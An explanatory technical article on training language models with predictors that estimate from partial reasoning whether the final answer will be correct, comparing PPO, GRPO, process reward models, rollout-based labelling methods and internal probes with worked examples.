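# Predicting answer correctness from partial reasoning as a reward for training language models

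## How a chain of thought is rewarded, and what a prediction adds

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a language model writes out between a question and its final answer. Writing it out improves accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of school arithmetic problems when trained to show its working, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Developers improve the reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer, and training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of successful attempts more likely.

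The check comes at the end and covers only the answer. A *predictor* is a second model, or a readout from inside the model being trained, that uses partial reasoning to estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct. The hope is to use these estimates to tell which parts of an attempt helped and which hurt, so that training can reward them differently.

### One attempt, and the formula that learns from it

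Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a problem small enough to follow by hand. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator minus seven. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a model makes this attempt:

1. It calls the numerator x and writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
2. It cross-multiplies and writes 5x = 6x − 7, forgetting to double the 7.
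3. It concludes that x = 7.

The model in training is called the *policy*. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *prefix* is the question together with the reasoning written so far. Choosing a token only adds that token to the prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choices. A *rollout* is one continuation that the policy samples from a prefix through to a final answer. The *outcome reward*, R, is given once, after the last token, and is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, as in the attempt above.

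Training moves the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. That direction is the *policy gradient*, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write for language models as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, π_θ is the policy with those weights, and T is the number of tokens in an attempt. 𝔼 means an average over the policy's own attempts. At position t, s_t is the prefix and a_t is the token the policy chose next. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely after that prefix. The *advantage*, A_t, measures how much better or worse the token was than the policy's average choice at that point. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less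 likely.

Training methods have to estimate the true advantage, and much of the difference between them is in how they do it. The simplest estimate is the outcome reward itself, which makes every token of a correct attempt more likely and ignores wrong attempts. Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the policy's usual success rate on the question, works better. If the policy solves the fraction problem 40% of the time, each token of the failed attempt gets 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, including the tokens of step 1, which set up the right equation.

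A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens but receives only one reward, at the end, so it is hard to tell which tokens deserve credit. This is the *credit assignment problem*. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes it to sparse rewards, which are zero at every token but the last. Giving every token equal credit also ignores how unequally steps contribute. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the chance of a correct answer in solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one solution they print, only one step raises the chance, and the model finishes correctly every time when it continues from there.

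### PPO and GRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO gathers a batch of attempts and then makes several rounds of updates on it. This saves data, but the policy can drift far from the one that produced the attempts. To limit the drift, PPO tracks the ratio r_t between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximises the smaller of r_t·A_t and clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_t, where A_t is the token's advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase this objective. Over seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. To estimate the advantage, PPO uses a *critic*, a network that learns alongside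 the policy to predict, from each prefix, how much reward is still to come. The critic therefore already predicts success from partial reasoning, but PPO uses its prediction as a baseline and not as a reward.

GRPO drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, which is a heavy load on memory, and a reward that falls only on the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in DeepSeek's runs, and compares them with each other. Every token of answer i gets the same advantage:

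$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. The clipping stays. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH this way, with scores from a trained reward model as the R_i. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the formula with a plain 0/1 check of the answer, which makes the arithmetic easy to see. If 40% of the group is right, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.49, and every token of the failed fraction attempt gets (0 − 0.40)/0.49, or about −0.82. If the whole group is right, or the whole group wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. The group's average reward is a reasonable estimate of the policy's chances on the question. But GRPO has no such estimate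 for any later prefix, and so it cannot tell step 1 from step 2.

### Success probability

Write V(prefix) for the *success probability*: the chance that a given policy, continuing from that prefix, ends with a correct answer. Because R is either 0 or 1, this chance equals the expected reward, which reinforcement learning calls the *value* of a state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s, \pi\right] = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid s, \pi)$$

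Since a prefix is only text, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate the chance of success from it by feeding it back to the policy, sampling several rollouts and taking the share that succeed. The numbers below for the fraction attempt are invented but not unusual.

| Point in the attempt | Success probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.40 | |
| After step 1 (correct equation) | 0.60 | +0.20 |
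| After step 2 (the 7 not doubled) | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| After step 3 (final answer 7, wrong) | 0 | −0.10 |

The success probability after step 2 is 0.10 rather than 0 because the policy goes back and corrects the slip in one continuation out of ten. The changes in the last column are the steps' advantages, because with no reward before the end and no outside randomness, a step's advantage is V after it minus V before it. Step 2 gets most of the blame, and step 1 gets credit even though the attempt failed.

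Outcome rewards alone would eventually give step 1 the right credit too. Of all the attempts that begin with step 1, 60% succeed and get 1 − 0.40 = +0.60, while 40% fail and get −0.40. The average is 0.36 − 0.16 = +0.20, as in the table. So giving every token the same credit is right on average but very noisy in any single attempt. With these numbers, it takes about two dozen attempts through step 1 before the average is two standard errors above zero, and real attempts rarely repeat a step word for word. A good estimate of V gives the +0.20 from a single attempt. The main benefit of a prediction is therefore that the model needs fewer attempts to learn the same thing. The prediction doesn't change the training objective, at least while it is used only to estimate the advantage.

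The superscript π in the formula matters because success probability depends on the policy as well as the prefix, so the same text can have different correct values for different policies. From the prefix that ends with the slip in step 2, the policy in training has a success probability of 0.10. A stronger solver that habitually substitutes its answer back into the question would find that 7/14 is not 2/5 and repair the error, so its probability from the same prefix might be 0.90. It would also have a probability near 1 from the question alone, so step 1 would add almost nothing. A solver too weak to reach the correct answer from any of these points would have a probability of 0 at all of them.

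This leaves open whose success probability to use. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends measuring progress with a *prover*, a policy different from the one in training. Even a single model's V changes as its weights are updated, so a predictor that was accurate earlier in training may no longer be. V also depends on how rollouts are sampled. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, warns that an average over rollouts is unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them.

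Rollouts also take a lot of compute, since each prefix being evaluated needs several complete continuations. A trained predictor replaces them with one pass over the text. Training can then use its estimate as a baseline for the final reward or as a reward for each step.

### "Will the answer be correct?" and "Is this step correct?"

A predictor of V estimates whether the final answer will be correct. One could instead train a model to judge whether the latest step is correct. People often confuse these two targets, partly because the name *process reward model* (PRM) covers both. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate them by what the training labels mean. A "value" label gives the chance that the final answer will be correct, and a "correctness" label records whether the step is correct on its own.

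A wrong step can lead to a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model rewarded only for final answers during training. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly finds that he uses six a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12. A judge of steps should reject the statement about days, but a predictor of V should rate it close to 1, because a policy that has written it is almost certain to write 12 next.

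A valid step can also make no progress. From the correct equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, a model may add 1 to both sides and get (4x − 7)/(3x − 7) = 7/5. The new equation is true but brings the answer no closer, so V stays near 0.60, or perhaps drops slightly because the algebra is messier. When Lightman and colleagues hired people to label steps, they included a "neutral" label for steps like this. In the first phase, where the solution continued from any acceptable step, some solutions got stuck producing reasonable statements without making progress. When they later turned step labels into a score for the whole solution, the best rule counted neutral steps as good. This does little harm when the score is used to pick among finished solutions, but it is more worrying if the same score rewards a policy for each step it writes.

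The two targets may differ less in practice than the examples suggest. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on final-answer labels and found that its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. Some of the gap probably comes from timing. In a failed solution, humans label the steps before the first mistake "correct", while the final-answer label for those steps is "incorrect". A good predictor of V cannot foresee the mistake, so it matches the human label. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer.

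However, the later paper *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that reward models trained on step labels from rollouts were much worse at finding the specific wrong step than a model trained on human step labels, even though the rollouts started from about 500,000 questions. Learning to predict whether a solution can still succeed may therefore not teach a model to locate the error.

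### Three papers behind the present methods

The method for training the predictor comes from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution 1 or 0 by its final answer, and trained a *verifier* to predict that label after every token, which they called a "token-level value function". It learned more slowly than a verifier that predicted only once, at the end, but performed better in the end. They suspected that judging the whole solution kept the model from merely memorising answers. In their printed examples, the verifier's confidence starts low and rises over the course of a good solution. In one bad solution, it falls after the text gives a total of $64 instead of $88.

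They used the verifier only to choose among finished solutions, typically 100 per problem. A 6-billion-parameter model with the verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Choosing among more than 400 solutions made results worse, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Training methods took the easily obtained 0/1 label and the prediction at every token from this work.

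Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind brought reward models into training. They used *expert iteration*, which repeatedly samples many attempts, keeps the best by some criterion, and trains the policy to imitate them. One version kept attempts with correct final answers. Another kept the finished attempt that an outcome-trained reward model scored highest. A third built each attempt step by step, using a model trained on human labels for individual steps to choose from 96 candidates at each step. When training started from a model that had already learned from human solutions, and the trained model gave a single answer per question, the three versions had error rates of 35.0%, 31.2% and 34.4%, respectively.

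So selecting solutions with a learned estimate of correctness worked better than selecting them with correctness itself, which seems strange at first. The paper's explanation is that the reward model favours solutions that reach the right answer through sound reasoning. In runs that started without human solutions, the share of correct answers containing a reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the reward model replaced the answer check. This drop is only suggestive, because the first figure ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 2.6% to 8.4%, depending on whether one or both human raters had to object.

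Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of single steps across 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models' training sets were not comparable, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train the policy, and called reinforcement learning "a natural next step".

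*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from ranking finished solutions with process reward models (PRMs) to training with them. Math-Shepherd, an early example, replaced human labels with automatic ones and used the step scores as rewards in PPO. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome-trained models at choosing among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where plain outcome rewards sometimes do better.

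## How the predictor gets its training labels

Training labels for the predictor have to come from 0/1 outcomes, because we can directly observe whether the policy reaches the right answer from a given prefix, but not its probability of doing so. Labelling methods differ in how many outcomes they collect for each prefix and in their loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. These choices also determine what the predictor estimates, which is sometimes the success probability and sometimes closer to whether the steps so far are correct.

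### Copying the outcome onto every prefix

The cheapest method takes finished solutions, checks each final answer, and gives every prefix of a solution that solution's outcome. The failed fraction attempt would yield four training examples (the bare question and the prefixes after steps 1, 2 and 3), all with the label 0. For the prefix after step 1 this looks plainly wrong, since step 1 is correct and the success probability there is 0.60. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on such labels anyway, and Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a proof of why it works. Up to averaging, their loss is

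$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\left(f_\theta(s_{i,t}) - R_i\right)^2$$

where f_θ is the predictor, s_{i,t} is solution i up to step t, and R_i is 1 or 0 depending on solution i's final answer. Take all the solutions that pass through one particular prefix, and suppose a share q of them succeed. If the predictor outputs v at that prefix, its average squared error is

$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

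The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = q. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no labels, is also smallest there. Its average is −q log v − (1 − q) log(1 − v), and the slope, (v − q)/(v(1 − v)), is negative below q and positive above it. Each label on step 1 is 0 or 1, but the output that minimises either loss is 0.60, the success probability of whichever policy wrote the solutions.

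The proof counts solutions that share exactly the same prefix, but long solutions almost never do. If only one solution passes through a prefix, the output that minimises the loss there is that solution's own label, 0 or 1, which a large network could memorise. In practice, the method therefore relies on the network giving similar prefixes similar predictions. Experiments suggest that it does, because the predictor helped with unfinished solutions to new problems, where memorised outcomes would have been useless. Yu and colleagues used it to steer a search in which the policy writes several candidate next steps and continues from those with the highest predicted success. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 11% of puzzles without the search and 78.7% with it, at 20 candidates per step. A majority vote over 100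 complete attempts solved only 11.7%.

This method needs no rollouts beyond the solutions themselves, but its labels are noisy. At a true success probability of 0.60, a single 0/1 label has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the labels along one solution all err in the same direction.

### Counting successes from each prefix

Going back to each prefix and finishing it several times reduces the noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution into steps and gave the prefix after each step to a second model, the *completer*, which wrote N rollouts from there. If K of them reach the correct answer, the *soft label* is the fraction K/N. The *hard label* is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 if every rollout fails. Either kind goes into the cross-entropy loss

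$$L = -\sum_{t}\left[\,y_t \log f_\theta(s_t) + (1-y_t)\log\left(1-f_\theta(s_t)\right)\right]$$

with y_t as the label of the prefix after step t.

Wang and colleagues had two models each write 15 solutions to every training problem in MATH and in GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems from Cobbe and colleagues. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 solutions. A seven-billion-parameter completer then wrote eight rollouts from each step, which comes to about 21 million rollouts if solutions average six steps. Wang and colleagues list the cost of this computation as a limitation, though they regard it as far lower than the cost of human labellers.

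The resulting labels produced a reward model good enough to train a policy. Using its score after every step as a reward in PPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. A reward model that scored only the finished solution raised the same policy's accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. On the 500-problem MATH sample, however, using the step-by-step reward model to choose among 256 of the improved policy's solutions gave 41.1%, slightly worse than a majority vote at 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy, and they suggest repeating the labelling as the policy improves.

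### Hard labels against soft labels

Suppose the true success probability is 0.3 and N = 8. The soft label is right on average, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/8), or about 0.16. The hard label is 0 only if all eight rollouts fail, which happens with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%. So a prefix from which the policy usually fails gets the label "good" about 94% of the time. The same arithmetic for the fraction attempt gives:

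| Point in the attempt | Success probability | Standard error of soft label | Chance that hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| After step 1 (correct equation) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.999 |
| After step 2 (the 7 not doubled) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| After step 3 (wrong answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor trained on hard labels converges to the values in the last column, because the loss is always lowest at the average label. Step 2 would still get a large penalty, with a drop of 0.43 instead of the true 0.50. Step 1 would get almost no credit, because its true gain of 0.20 shrinks to less than 0.02. Hard labels therefore keep much of the information about serious errors but lose most of the information about progress, at least on questions that the policy can sometimes solve.

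More rollouts reduce the soft label's error, but they also make a hard label of 1 more likely, even after a mistake. With 32 rollouts, the prefix after the slip gets a hard label of 1 about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human verdict 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. They still trained on hard labels for convenience, and found that the type of label made no substantial difference to how well the resulting models chose among solutions.

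Other comparisons gave conflicting results. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both soft and hard labels and tested how accurately they classified single steps as correct or incorrect. Soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%. A third version, trained on comparisons between alternative next steps, reached 64.2%. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team found no real difference on raw rollout data, but a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering out doubtful examples. They also tried stricter hard labels, which counted a step as good only if the share of successful rollouts passed a threshold. They tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

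The Qwen result makes sense if the goal is to judge steps. A correct step on a hard problem may lead to a correct answer in only one of eight rollouts, and a soft label of 0.125 would penalise the step because the problem is hard. Luo's result is harder to explain this way, because there soft labels were better at judging steps too. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues had first removed questions too easy or too hard for their model, which takes out many of the correct steps with very low success rates. For estimating the success probability, the table above gives little reason to use hard labels.

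### Searching for the first bad step

Binary search can find where a solution went wrong with fewer rollouts than running eight at every step. Luo and colleagues use it in a method they call OmegaPRM. They take a solution with a wrong answer and generate k = 8 rollouts from its midpoint. If any succeed, they assume the first half is sound and search the second half; if all fail, they search the first half. In their worked example, the error is in step 7. The search tests the prefix ending at step 4, where a quarter of the rollouts succeed, then the one ending at step 6, where half do, and then the one ending at step 7, where none do. For a solution of M steps, this takes about k·log₂M rollouts instead of k·M, or 32 instead of 128 for 16 steps.

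The search relies on the assumption that rollouts succeed if and only if the prefix contains no error, but the fraction problem shows that this is optimistic. If each rollout has a 0.10 probability of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. When that is the probability after the slip in step 2, the search has a 57% chance of missing the slip and attributing the error to step 3. When it is the probability after a correct prefix on a hard problem, the search has a 43% chance of reporting an error that isn't there. Either mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the steps, whereas in a per-step scheme it would make only one label wrong.

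OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, so that a failed rollout from one search can be the starting solution for the next. To choose among them it scores each rollout r from a prefix s by

$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot 0.9^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/500}$$

where MC(s) is the share of successes from s and len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens. A second term favours prefixes that the search has seldom visited. The highest scores go to short rollouts that failed from a promising prefix, on the theory that avoidable mistakes teach the most. This changes which prefixes enter the training set. It doesn't bias the label on any one of them, and Luo and colleagues used the soft label for their main results.

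With the same amount of compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and labelling every step produced 200,000, a factor of 75. The downstream benefit was smaller. In the main result, Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500-problem MATH sample rose from 51% to 69.4%, but the higher figure comes from a vote over 64 solutions, weighted by the reward model. An unweighted vote reached 67.2%, so the reward model contributed about two of the 18 points. Reward models trained on Math-Shepherd's data or on human labels contributed 0 and 0.4 points, respectively.

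### Treating the count as a count

A soft label of 0.25 could be 2 successes out of 8 or 250 out of 1,000, and the cross-entropy loss treats both alike. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object that this makes the predictor fit a noisy fraction as if it were exact. Their model, BetaPRM, outputs two numbers for each prefix: an expected success probability μ, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration κ, which expresses how far to trust it. Together these describe a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the possible values of the success probability, with parameters a = μκ and b = (1 − μ)κ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the count that the completer actually produced:

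$$\Pr(K \mid N, a, b) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K+a,\;N-K+b)}{B(a,\,b)}$$

where B is the Beta function, a standard normalising factor.

If the predictor output only a probability p, with no concentration, the count would follow a binomial distribution. The negative log-likelihood would then be N times the ordinary cross-entropy against K/N, plus a constant. Ordinary soft-label training therefore already treats the count as a binomial observation, and its loss is minimized at the correct probability. BetaPRM adds the concentration κ. For μ = 0.3 and N = 16, the standard deviation of K/N is about 0.11 under the binomial and 0.23 with κ = 4. When prefixes with similar representations in the model have very different values of K/N, a low κ gives the lowest loss.

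Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to |μ − K/N|·κ, which discourages high concentration κ when the score μ is far from the observed fraction K/N. They block this term from changing μ because it would otherwise pull μ towards the noisy fraction again. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by about one point.

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on vision-language models, using a public dataset with 16 rollouts per prefix. It beat a standard PRM by 1.29 to 3.37 points on average, depending on the base model, at choosing the best of 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems. Part of this gain may come from the selection rule, which subtracts a penalty for each step with an unreliable score. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM. The reliability estimate also helped decide when to stop sampling. A scheme that stopped once one solution was safely ahead, and otherwise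 resampled from doubtful prefixes, used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, with slightly higher accuracy. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, although a reliability estimate seems at least as useful for that, because a wrong score would change the policy's weights.

### What rollout labels get wrong

The probability of success depends on the policy, so every rollout label depends on the completer. The stronger solver that usually repairs the doubled-7 slip would give that wrong step a soft label near 0.9 and a hard label of 1, while a completer too weak for the problem would label correct steps 0. Some rollouts also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as in the face-mask problem. All of these soft labels are fair estimates of the completer's chance of success, but they are misleading when used to judge whether a step is correct, or when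 the policy in training has a different chance of success. This is one reason the choice of prover matters.

Wang and colleagues found that a completer that had not seen the test questions during its own training produced markedly worse labels than one that had.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* measures the damage by comparing reward models trained on labels from different sources, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step of a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and is low if either is low. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight finished solutions, and only that solution's final answer is graded.

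| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The model trained on human labels was best at locating errors, despite having the fewest training examples. Its advantage came mostly from hard problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollout data did better, scoring 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored only 19.8 against 44.3, locating 12% of the errors and rejecting almost half of the correct solutions. This would be expected if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from sound prefixes. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data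 erred in the opposite direction, accepting 95% of the correct solutions but finding only 4% of the errors.

On best-of-8, the Qwen team's rollout data did better than both the judge's and the humans' labels, although no source beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. This reversal makes sense because picking a solution with a correct final answer requires predicting success, which is what rollout labels measure. It also explains why Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both report beating human labels, since they tested selection. The Qwen study is therefore strong evidence against using rollout labels to find errors, but rather weak evidence against using them to predict success.

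Another result in the study supports this reading. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which is reasonable if each score is the chance that one step is correct. But success probabilities at successive prefixes partly measure the same thing, and the last one already covers the whole solution. The Qwen team found that the last score alone selected solutions better than the product or the minimum for rollout-trained models, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

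Their remedy is *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge model put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed, and a model trained on these matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. A larger run of the same method produced a seven-billion-parameter PRM with an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, the first of their models to beat the majority vote. But the filter removes the cases in which a step's correctness doesn't match its chance of leading to a right answer. The remaining data can teach a model to judge whether steps are correct, but not how likely a policy is to recover from a mistake.

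### Step labels from outcomes alone

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also train a model to judge steps, but without rollouts, a second model or human labels. They use the same kind of data as Yu and colleagues, finished solutions with a 0/1 outcome, but change the loss. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. The model outputs a probability p_t that the prefix up to step t contains an error. They combine these probabilities into one number for the whole solution and compare only that number with the outcome.

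The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest p_t. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model soon gave meaningful outputs only for the last prefix and a constant for all the others. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so it is enough to predict the outcome, and nothing in the loss rewards the model for getting the earlier ones right. They use a weighted average instead:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

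Every prefix gets some weight, and those with a higher error probability get more. When the temperature τ is near zero, the formula gives roughly the maximum error probability, and when τ is large, it gives roughly the plain average. The loss is the cross-entropy between p̂ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is wrong.

In the fraction attempt, ideal outputs would be 0 after step 1 and 1 after steps 2 and 3. At τ = 1 these give p̂ = 0.84, so the loss is still above zero, and the model could reduce it on this attempt by flagging step 1 as well. But step 1 also occurs in successful solutions, where flagging it would raise the loss. In this three-step example, flagging step 1 outright lowers the total loss only if more than about 84% of the solutions that contain it fail. At τ = 0.2 the ideal outputs give p̂ = 0.997, so flagging step 1 would barely reduce the loss on the failed attempt.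 Jia and colleagues prove that the true step labels are the only minimum if τ is small enough and correct prefixes don't occur too disproportionately in failed solutions. In their main experiments, however, they used τ = 1, which worked better on one part of ProcessBench.

They trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions after deleting its step labels. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2, against 38.1 for the best competing method and 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's original labels. With a three-billion-parameter model, it was 37.6, against 30.9 for the next best method, an implicit process reward, which computes step scores from the probabilities of two language models. The margin at seven billion parameters is small, and the competing method scored higher on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. The score on the MATH part is slightly inflated because they chose τ on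 that part.

Human labels still work better than labels derived from final answers. One reason may be noise in the outcomes, since a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck is labeled correct. In a test with less of this noise, Jia and colleagues used PRM800K and labeled a solution wrong if humans had found an error in it. With these whole-solution labels and τ = 0.2, their method almost matched a model trained on every step label. This suggests that the lack of step labels hurts performance less than the unreliable link between answers and reasoning.

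### What the labels cost and what the cost buys

The table gives the rollouts that each method needs on top of the solution it labels.

| Method | Source | Extra rollouts per solution | With 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome | Yu and colleagues | none | 0 |
| Weakest link | Jia and colleagues | none | 0 |
| Binary search | Luo and colleagues | 8 × log₂(steps) | 32 |
| Fixed count per step | Wang and colleagues | 8 × steps | 128 |
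| Fixed count, with reliability | Li and colleagues | 16 × steps | 256 |
| Rollouts with consensus filter | *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* | 8 × steps, plus a reading by the judge | 128, or about 320 per solution kept |

A fixed count is inefficient because some prefixes need fewer rollouts. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 rollouts at a success probability of 0.5 but only 9 at 0.1. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) begin with 6 rollouts per prefix and add more, up to 32, while the estimate is still uncertain. They also sort the rollouts into three groups by length and by the model's confidence, and estimate a success rate for each group. They then average these rates, weighted by the number of rollouts in each group, which equals the overall fraction of successes. The label is therefore an ordinary soft label,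 though the grouping affects when sampling stops.

The one direct test of whether eight rollouts per step are worth the compute found a modest benefit. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built a model with two outputs, one for the correctness of the steps so far, trained on labels from a judge model, and one for the chance of future success. They varied only the labels for the second output. When the model picked the best of 128 solutions on the 500-problem MATH sample, it scored 61.8% with copied outcomes, 62.1% with hard labels and 62.4% with soft labels. With 512 solutions, the figures were 61.1%, 62.8% and 63.4%. The first output was the same in all three versions, which probably narrows the differences, but soft labels did best and copied outcomes did worst, as expected.

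The compute used to write 128 rollouts for one 16-step solution could instead produce about 60 new solutions, and copying each one's outcome to all of its prefixes would label them without any rollouts. Using copied outcomes, Chen and colleagues got 61.3% from 15,000 questions with 8 solutions each, and 57.9% from 3,750 questions with 30 each, even though the total number of solutions was similar. With 15,000 questions, 30 solutions each did no better than 15. If new questions with known answers are available, solving them is likely to be a better use of compute than writing more rollouts on the old ones.

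Reinforcement learning further strengthens the case for copied outcomes over soft labels. Soft labels go out of date as the policy changes, and updating them requires new rollouts. Copied outcomes can be updated without extra sampling, because training already samples complete attempts from the current policy and checks their answers. Jia and colleagues point to the same advantage for their method, which could in principle update the reward model alongside the policy without extra sampling, though they have not yet tried this.

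## Predictions read from the reasoning model itself

The predictors described so far are separate models that read the policy's text. Two other signals come from the policy itself and take less compute. A small classifier called a *probe* can use the internal activations the policy computes as it writes to estimate whether the final answer will be correct. The correct answer is known during training, so one can also measure how likely the policy is to give that answer after each part of its reasoning.

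### How a probe works

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a *hidden state*, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a prediction

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training fits w and b and leaves the policy's own weights alone. The labels can be the same 0/1 outcomes that train other predictors, with the same cross-entropy loss. The attraction is cost. The policy has already computed h, so a prediction takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a second model's pass over the text.

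The usual measure of a probe is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged but make the predictions badly wrong as success probabilities.

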